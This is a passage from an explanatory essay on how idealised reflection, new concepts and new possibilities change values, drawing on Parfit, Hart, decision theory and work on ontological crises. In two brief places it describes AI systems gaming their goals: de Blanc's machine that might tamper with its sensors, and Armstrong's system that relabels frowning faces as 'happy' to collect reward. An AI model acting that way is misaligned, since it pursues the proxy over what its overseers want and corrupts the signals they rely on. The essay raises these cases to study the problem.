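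In a second paper, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether the philosophers had answered too quickly. They made some participants wait and encouraged them to consider other versions of the scenario before answering, but this did not reduce the effects. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said that they were experts on these issues or that they had already held a stable opinion.

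These results make it hard to argue that training in philosophy protects people from order effects. They are much weaker evidence about long reflection, because a pause during a questionnaire is very short compared with the thousand years that Carlsmith's copies have. Someone with that much time could consider the cases in every order and compare their reactions, but they might still not settle on one answer. If Marta discovers that she judges Push and Switch alike in one order and differently in the other, she knows that order has influenced her, but she still has to decide which reaction to keep.

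The experiments also measured differences between groups, so they don't show how many individuals would have answered differently. A group's average can shift even if most of its members would give the same answer in either order.

### Butterfly effects in extrapolated volition

In 2008, a reader of Yudkowsky's essays on metaethics raised an objection of this kind to his idea of coherent extrapolated volition. The reader pointed out that a person's mood on hearing an argument could influence which arguments they came to trust, so small differences at the start of an extrapolation might grow into large ones. Wei Dai has raised the related possibility that a person's moral judgements settle in different places depending on the order in which they hear arguments, or never settle because the person keeps moving between positions.

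How serious this objection is depends on whether the differences between routes grow or fade as reflection continues. A reflection with ten choices between two options has 2^10, or 1,024, possible routes. If most of them eventually lead to the same values, the order of the choices hardly matters. The objection shows only that we can't assume they will.

Yudkowsky replied that the machine should act only where people's extrapolated wishes cohere, as his proposal already required. This is a sensible limit on what the machine does when the runs disagree, but it does not determine what the person values in those cases. It also requires some way of choosing which runs to compare. Ten runs that vary only the order in which the person reads the books may agree where ten that also vary the person's company would not.

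Moderate idealisation might be more stable than extreme idealisation. If Marta thought for ten times as long with twice her present intelligence, her values might change in much the same way in every run, even though the runs would diverge if she went on without limit. They could approach the same broad set of values and then settle on different versions of it. This is a reason to be more confident about the early stages of reflection, but someone would have to decide where to stop.

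### Grounds for expecting agreement

Derek Parfit, a British moral philosopher, made the best-known modern case for convergence in *On What Matters* (2011). He argued that improved versions of three rival theories support the same principles. Kantians look for principles that everyone could rationally will, contractualists for principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and rule consequentialists for principles whose general acceptance would have the best results. Parfit compared defenders of the three theories to people climbing the same mountain from different sides.

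He also hoped for agreement beyond these theories. He claimed that people would have sufficiently similar beliefs about what matters if they knew the relevant facts, used the same concepts, understood the arguments and were free from distorting influences. Much present disagreement does involve factual mistakes, self-interest or people talking past each other, so ideal conditions would presumably remove a good deal of it, though how much would remain is uncertain. The claim also needs an account of what counts as a distorting influence. It becomes trivial if the term covers whatever leads people away from the shared view.

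Parfit was a realist, and convergence would be easier to explain if everyone were discovering the same truths. An anti-realist could appeal to human nature instead. People everywhere need food, company and safety, and most feel sympathy, resentment and love for their children. Because they start with so much in common, reflection might lead them to similar values.

But people who start with similar views may have differences that appear only later. Suppose Marta thinks what matters in a life is pleasure, and her brother thinks it is getting what one wants. They agree about nearly every case they meet, because people who get what they want are usually pleased. But they disagree about a machine that would give someone endless pleasure while all their plans failed. They will meet such cases more often as they develop their views further and consider stranger options. In Baumgaertner and Lassiter's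 simulations, giving agents' intuitions a common pattern helped the agents agree, but only when each agent had few intuitions.

Agreement on what to reject is more plausible. People who disagree about the best life or the fairest tax can agree that torturing someone for fun is wrong. A Kantian can object because it uses the victim and a utilitarian because it causes pain, so neither has to give up their theory to agree. In the case of the three judgements, Marta has reason to reject paving the whole garden whichever order she follows, because it would be bad for birds, flowers and children.

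Such agreement may survive many routes of reflection, and it gives people something to act on. But it leaves a great deal undecided, just as agreeing not to pave a garden leaves open what to plant in it. Some routes might not preserve even this much agreement, since someone could start with very cruel values and make them more consistent without becoming kinder.

In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term effects of AI, argued that convergence is unlikely in practice if it requires most people to arrive at the right view of what is good and be motivated to promote it. This is partly because people who agree today may do so because they need the same things, such as health, wealth and security, to pursue quite different ends. As these things become easier to obtain, the differences between people's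 ends may matter more.

Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish agreeing about values from being motivated to act on them. The agreement Parfit hoped for would not guarantee that motivation. Marta could decide after long reflection that the children with malaria matter as much as her brother, and still send him the money. They also distinguish both from accuracy, because on a realist view everyone could converge on a mistake. If values depend entirely on a person's own attitudes, Moorhouse and MacAskill see much less reason to expect different people to reach the same values, though they think people with different values could still gain a lot by bargaining.

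## What kinds of novelty can an agent meet?

In the computer models of reflection, agents never meet anything that their way of describing the world leaves out. Marta's four questions about plants, for example, distinguish only 16 kinds of plant. She could decide about all of them in an afternoon, but she could not decide in advance about a plant that matters for a reason her questions don't cover, such as pollen that makes the boy next door ill.

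### Five kinds of novelty

Novelty makes different demands on the person who meets it. It can bring:

- **A new fact about known possibilities.** Marta knew that a late frost might kill her fig tree, and one morning in April she finds that it has.
- **A new option.** A charity offers her a contract that would oblige all future owners of the garden to keep the meadow. She had often wondered whether the meadow would outlast her, but did not know that she could do anything about it.
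- **A new kind of experience.** Bees see ultraviolet patterns on petals that people cannot see. Suppose an implant would let Marta see them too, as a colour she has never seen before.
- **A new concept.** Ecologists call a species a keystone species if many others depend on it far more than its numbers suggest. Once Marta has this concept, she can care about the part a plant plays as well as about the plant.
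- **A new kind of being with interests.** Suppose biologists discover that an ant colony can suffer although no single ant can. Marta has views about animals in pain, but all the animals she had in mind had one body each. She does not know whether digging up half a nest is more like a haircut or an amputation.

Ordinary learning, as most theories of rational belief describe it, handles the first kind. A person starts with a list of possibilities and a probability for each. When she learns that some are false, she rules them out and scales up the probabilities of the rest. Marta thought the fig tree had a 20% chance of dying, and now she puts the probability that it died at 100%. She already knew that if it died she would mind and would plant something hardier.

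A new option is nearly as easy if it leads to familiar results. Marta can judge the contract by asking how much she wants the meadow to survive and how much less the house would sell for. But some new options change more than what a person can choose. Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, an essay on whether human values are fixed, gives the example of modern contraception, which also raised questions about marriage, sex and the social role of women. Artificial wombs might raise similar questions about parenthood.

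Ordinary learning helps less with the other three kinds. Marta can collect statistics on how people with the implant feel about it, but she cannot learn from them what the colour looks like, and the experience may be transformative in Paul's sense. She could not have given any probability to "hawthorn is a keystone species" before she had the concept of a keystone species. The ant colony may require new facts, a new concept and a decision about whose interests count, all at once.

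Novelties also differ in how well they fit a person's existing ideas. If Marta finds an unfamiliar fern, she adds a page to her garden notebook and leaves the other pages alone. If she learns that fungi connect the roots of her plants, she may stop thinking of each plant as a separate thing to keep or pull up, and then she has to revise every page. People can also keep a new idea apart from the rest of their thinking, as when a physicist uses quantum mechanics at work and ordinary notions of solid objects at home.

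This second distinction applies to all five kinds of novelty. A new concept may fit easily with an agent's existing values, while a plain fact may not. Marta's change of heart about her lawn, for example, began with a fact about weedkiller. Novelty that doesn't fit may unsettle values that nobody had questioned, and the agent may not notice this until much later.

### Does a new situation require new values?

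Ammann argues that human values must change because people cannot foresee everything they will meet. Her argument has five steps:

1. People are bounded, meaning that they have limited memory, time and powers of thought.
2. They therefore have no complete representation of the world, and from their point of view it is open-ended.
3. As a result, they sometimes meet situations that they have never considered and towards which they have no evaluative stance.
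4. They need to form such a stance in order to function.
5. Forming a stance on something genuinely new changes their values.

The first three steps are hard to dispute. The fourth is too strong as a general rule, because people can function quite well while ignoring a new question, copying their neighbours or tossing a coin. Ammann needs only the weaker claim that people sometimes form a stance.

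Most of the difficulty lies in the fifth step. Ammann counts three things as changes of value. A person may replace one value with another, as Anna does when she comes to believe that animals matter morally and gives up meat. They may add a value, as Bob does when he comes to care about compassion as well as courage. Or they may refine a value, as Clara does when she comes to think that honesty rules out not only knowingly saying false things but also deceiving people with true statements.

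Ammann rejects the objection that the person's new value was latent all along and the new situation merely brought it out. This would have to be true of every value a person adopts, so their picture of the world would have had to contain, from the beginning, everything they would later value, which is not credible for a bounded mind.

This reply leaves out the fact that a general value can cover cases its holder has never considered. Someone who can double numbers can double a number that nobody has ever written down. Similarly, if Marta is against all suffering, her value covers an animal she has never imagined, as long as it is clear that the animal suffers. Once she learns that it does, she can apply the value she already has.

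Ammann has a better answer. Her test for genuine change is whether the person could have gone a different way. In her example, a child who hates violence might grow up to be a pacifist, or might decide that a state with a monopoly on force keeps violence to a minimum. Both positions develop the same early attitude. If the attitude and the facts do not determine which one the child adopts, adopting either adds something.

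We can apply this test to Marta's garden. If she finds a beetle she has never heard of and learns that it has lived in the region for ten thousand years, she only has to apply her concern for native wildlife, which already covers it. That concern doesn't settle whether she should welcome the butterfly from further south. One person who shares it might welcome the butterfly because nobody brought it there, and another might not because it was never part of the local wildlife. They could agree on every fact and both be faithful to the original value, so Marta has to add to that value to decide.

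A defender of fixed values could still say that only shallow values change. Ammann describes someone who wants a yellow box because it contains chocolates, and who loses interest when it is empty but still wants chocolate. Perhaps Garry, who learns to love poetry, has likewise only found another source of pleasure. Ammann objects that we could explain any change by supposing a deeper value behind it, and that "Garry seeks pleasure" does not help us predict whether he will come to like jazz. This is a good objection to very abstract values, but it is weaker against a specific one such as Marta's opposition to suffering, which does rule things out.

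So the argument supports only a weaker version of its last step. Some new situations only require applying old values in new ways. Many of the rest require refining those values, which Ammann counts as change but others might call clarification. Which label we use makes little difference to someone relying on idealised values, because if Marta's earlier reflection left the butterfly case undecided, neither label would settle it.

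### When the list of possibilities grows

Decision theorists have studied a related problem about belief. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage set out a theory of rational choice in which a person lists the possible states of the world, the available acts and the consequence of each act in each state. In his best-known example, a cook has broken five eggs into a bowl and wonders whether the sixth is rotten. The cook considers two states, good egg and rotten egg, and ignores everything else that might happen that day. Savage called such a simplified picture a small world. He knew nobody could list everything that might matter over a lifetime, and thought the theory suited problems that people could isolate like this.

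Within a small world, learning can only remove possibilities. Awareness growth means coming to consider new ones. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021), Steele and Stefánsson illustrate two forms of it with a visit to the cinema. You know that tonight's film is in French or German and is a thriller or a comedy, which makes four possibilities. In refinement, you realise that the language might be easy or difficult, which splits each possibility in two and makes eight. In expansion, you realise instead that the film might be a drama, which adds two possibilities to the original four.

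*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) models how a rational person's beliefs change in such cases. In the model, a state specifies which consequence each act would have. With two acts and two consequences there are 2² = 4 states. Discovering a third consequence raises the number to 3² = 9, while discovering a third act raises it to 2³ = 8. Columbus discovered a new consequence, because he had considered reaching India, turning back and sinking, but not finding another continent. The inventors of sound recording discovered a new act.

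People can also discover a new link between an act and a consequence when they already knew about both. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. The mosquitoes that carry yellow fever bred in the bowls. The doctors knew about the bowls and the fever but assigned zero probability to a connection between them. In the standard theory, evidence can never raise a probability of zero, so Karni and Vierø needed a different rule.

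Under reverse Bayesianism, the old possibilities keep their relative probabilities when a new one is added. Suppose Marta thinks the brown patches in her lawn come from frost (60%) or drought (40%), and a neighbour mentions a fungus she has never heard of. If she now gives the fungus 50%, she should give frost 30% and drought 20%, so that frost is still one and a half times as likely as drought. If she later rules out the fungus, ordinary Bayesian learning takes her back to 60% and 40%. The rule is called "reverse" because ordinary Bayesian learning removes possibilities and scales up the rest, while this rule adds possibilities and scales down the old ones.

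The rule does not determine the 50%. Karni and Vierø acknowledge this and reply that the standard theory does not determine the probabilities a person starts with either. That is fair, but the rule still helps Marta with frost and drought and not with the fungus.

### New outcomes and old preferences

The gap is wider for preferences. Karni and Vierø assume that a person's ranking of gambles over the old consequences stays the same when new ones appear, so her old utilities, the numbers that measure how much she wants each consequence, carry over. If Marta gives a lawn 0 and a meadow 10, she still does after hearing about the ultraviolet implant. But 12, 400 or −3 for the meadow in ultraviolet would all fit the theory equally well, so she has to find the value of the new outcome in some other way.

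The assumption that the old ranking should always survive is also open to doubt. After a summer of ultraviolet flowers, Marta might find the ordinary meadow dull and prefer an orchard. This change need not be irrational, but the assumption excludes it. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) later developed a more general version, in which discovering a new consequence can also rule out states that the person had thought possible. That makes the account of belief more realistic but does not supply the missing utility.

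Steele and Stefánsson argue that reverse Bayesianism is not a general requirement even for beliefs. In one of their examples, you see your partner entering your best friend's house when your partner claimed to be working late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise birthday party for you, which had not occurred to you. With invented numbers, you might have thought an affair twice as likely as a warm friendship before the suggestion, and half as likely after it. The ratio between these two old possibilities has changed because the new one bears on both, and you have not been unreasonable.

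The cinema example is a counterexample to the rule in cases of refinement. When you realise that the film's language may be easy or difficult, you remember that the owner is simple-minded and conclude that it will be easy. You associate easy language with thrillers, so you become more confident that the film is a thriller than that it is a comedy. A defender of the rule could reply that you should have worked this out earlier. Steele and Stefánsson answer that you could not have, because the reasoning required the idea of difficult language.

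Another defence divides the change into two stages. The person first becomes aware of the new possibility and keeps the old ratios, then learns something that alters them. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial because nothing prompts the second stage. They conclude that a new possibility can change how people understand the old ones, so there is no general way to separate the beliefs it affects from those it doesn't.

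Philosophers still disagree about how to repair the rule. Anna Mahtani's *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* raises a further problem for it and argues that no plausible restriction of the rule would give the right results. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds that we need a theory of how the set of possibilities changes before we can ask how beliefs should extend to the new set.

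These objections about belief also apply to preferences. Someone who had decided to confront their partner may decide to say nothing after hearing about the party, even though they want the same things as before. New concepts could also change preferences directly. Marta might prefer a rose to a hawthorn until she learns what a keystone species is, and then prefer the hawthorn. If so, she may have reached the wrong answer about two plants she knew well because she finished reflecting before she learned the concept.

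Steele and Stefánsson have also proposed that rational people should not expect their preference rankings to change as their awareness grows, though a change may surprise them. If Marta is confident that learning more ecology would make her prefer the hawthorn, she should prefer it already. This is sensible if she trusts what she will learn, but not if she expects the turf salesman to sway her.

### Is it worth refining one's values?

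*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) makes a similar assumption about expected changes and uses it to prove that refining one's values before acting is worthwhile if it takes no time or other resources. The mathematician I. J. Good had shown in 1967 that, under certain conditions, information about the world cannot make a rational person's prospects worse if getting it takes no resources. London and Mohseni wanted a comparable result for a person who is unsure what she values.

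In their model, refinement means splitting an option into more specific ones. Suppose Marta gives opening her garden to the children a value of 6, and keeping it closed a value of 5. She then notices that "opening the garden" could mean opening it in April, when the birds are nesting, or in August, when they have gone and the flowers have set seed. On reflection she gives April a value of 2 and August a value of 10. If she had thought the two months equally likely, her original 6 was the average of these values. Now she can choose August and get 10.

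The proof generalises this. The better of two parts is always worth at least as much as any average of them, and strictly more if they differ. Marta does not know in advance which distinctions she will discover, but she can expect to gain if three conditions hold:

- refinement is free;
- the value she gives the option now equals the average value she expects to give it after refinement;
- she thinks it possible that the parts will differ in value.

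Refinement can also remove a conflict between values. Opening the garden in August gives the children somewhere to play without harming the birds or flowers, so Marta does not have to decide how many nests an afternoon of play is worth. London and Mohseni show that this happens with some positive probability if the person regards such a discovery as possible, but they do not claim that it always happens.

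If each round of refinement takes the same effort and is expected to bring less than the one before, Marta should continue as long as the next round's expected gain is worth the effort. This rule gives a definite stopping point, at least for someone who can estimate the gains.

The second condition excludes experiences that transform a person's preferences. London and Mohseni set these aside and consider only people who are specifying more precisely what they already endorse. The altruist deciding whether to read the egoist novel therefore could not rely on their theorem. After reading it, she might rate her options more highly, but she would be rating them on an egoist's scale, and by her present values she would have lost something. The theorem supports reflection that a person already has reason to trust, but it does not show which reflection she has reason to trust.

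### Probabilities for what reflection will reveal

A simpler calculation shows where the benefit comes from and what it depends on. It involves finding out what a whole option is worth instead of splitting one into parts, so it is not an instance of London and Mohseni's theorem. Suppose Marta can dig a pond (option *a*) or plant a hedge (option *b*). She knows what both would look like and is sure the hedge is worth 4 to her. She is unsure how much she would care about a pond if she thought it over. It might be worth 10 or 0, which she considers equally likely.

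If she chooses now, she should dig the pond, with an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If she reflects first, she will dig the pond if it turns out to be worth 10 and plant the hedge otherwise, with an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. Reflection raises the expected value by 2, so she should reflect first if the downsides of doing so amount to less than 2.

The gain depends on the probability that the pond is worth 10:

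| Probability that *a* is worth 10 | Value of choosing now | Value of reflecting first | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 4.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 6.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 9.4 | 0.4 |

If reflection loses Marta nothing, she gains from it in every row, so she does not need to know the exact probability. If it loses her 1 unit of value, she should reflect in the two middle rows and choose at once in the other two. In all four rows, she assumes the pond is worth either 10 or 0.

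Now suppose that the pond would flood an ants' nest, and that Marta has not yet heard that colonies can suffer. Her calculation leaves this out. She could add a catch-all for "something I haven't thought of", as London and Mohseni suggest doing for options that nobody has yet considered. But she would have to give the catch-all a probability and a value, *v*, the average value of whatever she has not thought of, and she cannot work out *v* by thinking harder about ponds. Suppose she gives the catch-all a probability of 10% and divides the remaining 90% equally between 10 and 0. The pond is then worth 4.5 + 0.1*v*. She should plant the hedge if *v* is −50, which makes the pond worth −0.5, and dig if *v* is 50, which makes it worth 9.5.

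A gardener who met a complete surprise in three of her last ten projects has some reason to expect another. But the surprises she remembers were mostly about drainage and slugs, so they are a poor guide to how much it would matter to discover a new kind of suffering.

Karni and Vierø (2016) show that decision theory can include such numbers. They describe a person who expects to discover things she cannot yet imagine, and they represent her choices by a probability of such discoveries and a utility for consequences that she cannot describe and that may not even exist. However, they derive these numbers from preferences the person already has, so Marta cannot obtain *v* this way if she has no settled preference about risking discoveries she cannot describe. Even if she could, *v* would be a single figure for everything she had not thought of. When the biologists told her about the ants, she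 would still have to decide how much a colony's suffering matters.

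## What happens to values when their concepts break down?

Marta is against hurting animals. To apply this to an ant colony that suffers as a whole, she has to decide how many animals live in the nest, but her concept of an animal doesn't settle how to count them. People state their values using concepts such as "animal", "person" and "native", so a value may not settle a new case if one of its concepts doesn't clearly apply.

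### Definitions that leave cases open

The Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann held that the rules for using most concepts leave some unforeseen cases undecided. In 1945 he introduced the term "open texture" for this feature. Shapiro and Roberts (2019) define it more exactly in *Open Texture and Analyticity*. A word has open texture if there could be an object to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, given everything people have said and done with the word and all the non-linguistic facts.

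Waismann imagined going next door to check whether there is a cat in the room, then seeing it, stroking it and hearing it purr. Later the animal grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. Learning the word "cat" doesn't teach anyone whether to call this animal a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species.

He distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, but people can agree to call a man tall if he measures at least 1.835 metres. They cannot close the gaps in "cat" this way because they don't know where the gaps are. Chemists could identify gold by its spectrum, but even they might not know whether to call a substance "gold" if it passed every test for gold and also emitted a new kind of radiation.

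A more realistic example, which Shapiro and Roberts take from Simon Blackburn, is the word "mother". People could once assume that the woman who produced the egg also carried the child. Reproductive technology has separated these roles, and asking which woman is the real mother is fruitless. Speakers can extend the word to one of them, use it in several senses, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother". Any of these changes makes the language usable again, though further gaps may remain.

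Many philosophers exempt words for natural kinds. On their view, "gold" refers to whatever shares the underlying nature of the samples we call gold, so scientists can discover where the boundary lies. Shapiro and Roberts reply that people also classify things for other purposes. A cook groups tomatoes with lettuce, while a biologist groups them with oranges. Likewise, even if biologists settled what kind of thing an ant colony is, Marta would still have to decide whether her concern should follow their classification.

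*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* accepts Waismann's general idea but argues that he did not properly separate questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. Someone who hesitates over the giant cat may just need to know more about it. The example of the mother avoids this problem, since we can know exactly what each woman did and still be unsure what to call her.

### No vehicles in the park

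The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied open texture to rules. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he discusses a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule clearly excludes cars and buses, but it is unclear whether it excludes a child's electric toy car.

Hart traces the difficulty to two handicaps. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of circumstances, and as a result their aims are partly indeterminate. They have decided that quiet in the park matters more than letting people drive through it, but not whether it matters more than children's enjoyment of toy cars, because nobody thought of toy cars. Asking what they intended therefore does not help. Someone has to choose between quiet and the children's enjoyment, and the choice makes the original aim more definite.

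Lawmakers could try to prevent this by fixing the meaning of "vehicle", perhaps as anything with wheels and a motor. Hart thinks this achieves certainty by deciding cases before anyone knows what they involve. The rule would ban motorised wheelchairs, for example, whether or not anyone wanted it to. Rules of interpretation don't solve the problem, because they also use general words that need interpreting. Lawmakers can instead set a loose standard, such as "reasonable care", and leave courts to apply it.

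Hart thought some rules are less uncertain than others. A rule against killing works well because few circumstances change how people view a killing, and lawmakers can list most of them as exceptions. He adds that lawmakers could settle every case in advance if the world had a finite number of features and they knew them all.

In a 1958 debate with Hart, Lon Fuller went further. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) describes him as insisting that a rule's language could never determine a legal outcome by itself. An ambulance is clearly a vehicle, but few people would want the rule to keep it from someone having a heart attack in the park. People seem to rely on a rule's purpose even when its wording is clear. This is encouraging for anyone extending a value, because a purpose can guide them where a definition fails. But the toy car is difficult because the rule's purpose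 has a gap there too.

### One brother or two?

"Person" appears in more of our values than "vehicle" does. Parfit (1971), in *Personal Identity*, describes a case, adapted from the philosopher David Wiggins, in which surgeons divide his brain and put each half into a new body. Both of the people who wake up have his character and seem to remember his life. What has happened to him? There seem to be three possible answers:

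- He does not survive. But people have survived with half their brain destroyed, and he would presumably survive if surgeons transplanted only one half. Parfit asks how a double success could be a failure.
- He survives as one of the two people. But the halves are exactly similar, so nothing makes him one rather than the other.
- He survives as both. But the two could live at opposite ends of the earth and fail to recognise each other if they met, so it is hard to call them one person.

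Parfit concludes that the question may have no answer, just as there may be none to whether England was the same nation after 1066. He then separates the question of identity from what people want when they want to survive. He argues that his relation to each of the two people contains everything that matters in ordinary survival, so he has no reason to fear the operation as he would fear death. *The Indeterminacy of Identity* (Parfit 1993) defends this reasoning against a critic. If only one half of his brain survived, Parfit argues, the resulting person would be him. When both halves survive, his relation to each person is intrinsically the same as his relation to that single survivor. But a relation to two people cannot be identity, so identity cannot be what matters.

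Machines might produce similar cases without surgery. In *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, Parfit imagines a scanner that destroys his body and sends a blueprint to Mars, where another machine builds a replica. If the scanner left his body intact, there would be two people with equally good memories of his childhood.

Suppose Marta has promised her brother 10,000 euros, and he then divides into two men. Does she owe each of them 10,000, or 5,000, or nothing? On Parfit's approach, we would ask why she made the promise. If she was repaying a loan, 5,000 each would cover it. If she wanted to support her brother for a year, each man now needs the full amount. But she may have had both reasons and never decided which mattered more, because with one brother they led to the same payment.

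### Translating a goal into a new model

An agent faces an ontological crisis when its values are stated in terms of a picture of the world that it has come to reject. The phrase comes from de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An ontology here is an agent's model of what exists and how those things behave. In one of de Blanc's examples, programmers want a machine to keep part of a room at a certain temperature, which they define by the movement of atoms. The machine then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are neither basic nor clearly defined objects, so it is no longer clear what the machine should do.

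The programmers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, which do not depend on the machine's theory of matter. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because they care about the room, and a machine that cares only about readings might tamper with its sensors. He looks instead for a systematic way to translate the goal from the old model into the new one:

1. Describe each model as a finite list of states. For every action *x*, a table T gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state. A second table, A, gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state.
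2. Take the agent's utility function U, which scores the states of the old model.
3. Look for a mapping φ from the new model to the old one. For each new state, φ gives the probabilities that it corresponds to the various old states.
4. Look for a second mapping, ψ, from the old model to the new one. De Blanc writes it as φ⁻¹, though it need not be a true inverse.
5. Choose φ and ψ so that each model can stand in for the other as accurately as possible.
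6. Give each new state the average utility of the old states it corresponds to, weighted by the probabilities in φ.

The fifth step does most of the work. Suppose the agent wants to predict the result of an action in the new model. It could translate its present state into the old model with φ, work out the result there, and translate that result back with ψ. The answer should match what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and both models should predict similar sensor readings. With subscript 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one, the agent minimises

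Σₓ [D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ).

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, added up over all the states. This divergence is a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another, and it is zero if the two sets match exactly.

De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. The agent can move left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so U is 1 for the last square and 0 for the others. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. A program started from random mappings and improved them in small steps. The table below shows the best result from ten runs, with squares numbered from the left. The last column applies the same mapping to a different goal, standing on the second of the four old squares.

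| New square | Corresponding old square | Utility for de Blanc's goal | Utility if the goal was old square 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (50.3%) or 3 (49.6%) | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent still wants to stand at the right end, as most people would expect. The ends are easy to translate because the agent can see when it has reached one, but the squares in the middle translate less neatly. If the agent is on new square 2 and moves right, the new model predicts square 3. The route through the old model predicts square 4 with a probability of 71.5% and square 3 with a probability of 28.3%. The program accepted this mismatch because it found no pair of mappings that did better overall.

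The last column shows that after such a compromise, the agent would value the middle square about half as much as the second, though nothing in its original goal implied that half a success was possible. The 0.503 measures how closely two squares resemble each other in the models, and the method uses it to set how much the agent should care.

De Blanc presents the method as a way to open the subject. He calls it ad hoc and says it covers only one class of models and would take too much computation for large ones. It also assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same, and does not handle continuous models or time steps of different lengths. He suggests it might be better to use a single model, give utilities to only some of its states, and have the agent generalise to the rest.

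The method also ignores what the states are. De Blanc requires the mapping to depend only on the structure of the models, and to match them exactly if they have the same structure. In Carlsmith's example, Alfred's dog turns out to be a robot without feelings. Suppose his old model has a happy dog that wags its tail and a sad dog that whimpers, and his new model has a robot that wags or whimpers in exactly the same circumstances. The two models have the same structure, so the method would transfer all the value of a happy dog to a wagging robot, which Alfred would not accept. More detailed models might separate the two cases, since a vet would find different things inside a dog and a robot. But someone would have to know that the insides matter before deciding how much detail to include.

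### Crises in people

Humans may face the same problem, and *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (Dai, 2012) describes how they have avoided it so far. Dai imagines a robot that collects loose change around a house. Its model of the world contains everyday objects such as coins and pets. A prankster replaces the model with one based on particle physics, and the robot crashes because its goal refers to objects that the new model doesn't contain.

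Dai suggests that people's everyday model of the world has three basic categories: Self, Other People and Dumb Matter. In that model, pain is like a label attached to a person, and people can be selfish just by treating the thing labelled "self" differently. Physics contains no such labels, and nobody knows how to restate human values in terms of particles. People rarely need to, because they keep the everyday model and use physics only for particular tasks. For example, a doctor can use an X-ray machine without deciding which movements of particles make up pain.

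Dai considers this clever, but doubts that it would work if people had vast numbers of copies or merged into group minds without clear boundaries. One reader of Dai's essay pointed out that uploading (transferring a mind to a computer) would also make it harder to weigh everyone's views equally. The problem would affect both Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition and ordinary democracy, since both have to count people.

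Dai thinks there may be no principled way to translate the everyday model, because evolution put it together piecemeal. People dislike moral arbitrariness, so they would want a principled way to carry their values over, and without one some feelings of nihilism might be justified. Another reader thought the problem had too many solutions, because many different goals would make the robot collect change just as before. The two worries are close in practice, since picking one of a hundred equally good translations looks arbitrary if there is no reason to prefer it.

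LessWrong's *Ontological crisis*, an entry in the online forum's wiki, gives loss of faith in God as a clear example of a human going through such a crisis. Dai thinks it is a mild one at most, since a world without God still contains oneself, other people and matter. A reader objected that someone who derived every duty from God's will would have no duties left, but Dai doubted that anyone's values really worked like that. Bayesian Investor's *Ontological Crises* (2018) more generally criticises writers on the subject for tending to choose examples in which it is fairly obvious what humans would want to do.

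### Rules that fit every past case

Concept extrapolation means extending a concept to situations in which it no longer works as it used to. AI researcher Stuart Armstrong explains the idea to Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, in the episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. A concept typically breaks down because features that appeared together in every known case do not all appear in a new one.

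In one of Armstrong's examples, an AI system receives a reward for pictures labelled "happy". These all show smiling people, while pictures of people who are not smiling are labelled "sad". The system later becomes able to change the labels, so it can produce a frowning face labelled "happy". Its past rewards fit two goals equally well, one about faces and one about labels, and until then it had no reason to distinguish them.

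We can construct a similar case from Marta's garden. She has always been sure which plants and animals are native. The ones she accepts arrived without human help, and their kind lived in the region a thousand years ago. The ones she rejects came from a garden centre, and their kind did not live there. She now meets the butterfly that moved north by itself, and an orchid that died out locally and that botanists have planted again. Four rules fit all her past judgements:

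| Case | It arrived unaided | Its kind lived here | Both | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxeye daisy (familiar) | Native | Native | Native | Native |
| Tulip (familiar) | Not native | Not native | Not native | Not native |
| Southern butterfly (new) | Native | Not native | Not native | Native |
| Replanted orchid (new) | Not native | Native | Not native | Native |

More practice with familiar cases would not help, because Marta could classify a thousand more daisies and tulips correctly and all four rules would still fit. The number of rules that fit also grows quickly with the number of features. Two yes-or-no features have four combinations, and her past judgements settle two of them, which leaves 2² = 4 rules. If a third feature, such as whether local insects feed on the plant, had always varied with the other two, there would be eight combinations with six unsettled, and 2⁶ = 64 rules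 would fit.

She could not easily have listed the rules beforehand either. Armstrong's team trained image classifiers on pictures of two zeros, one above the other, and pictures of two ones. People notice two features that separate the two kinds of picture, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve of every zero separates them too. Which of these hundreds of features are worth distinguishing depends on which mixtures turn up. If some pictures have a zero above a one, it is useful to distinguish top from bottom, but pictures that mix the left and right halves of a digit need a different distinction.

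Some concepts have only one plausible successor. Armstrong's example is energy, which changed with relativity but remained recognisable. Temperature has at least two, because physicists now define it through energy and entropy while people still talk about how hot they feel. "Fire" and "air", as the ancient Greeks used them in physics, have no real successor.

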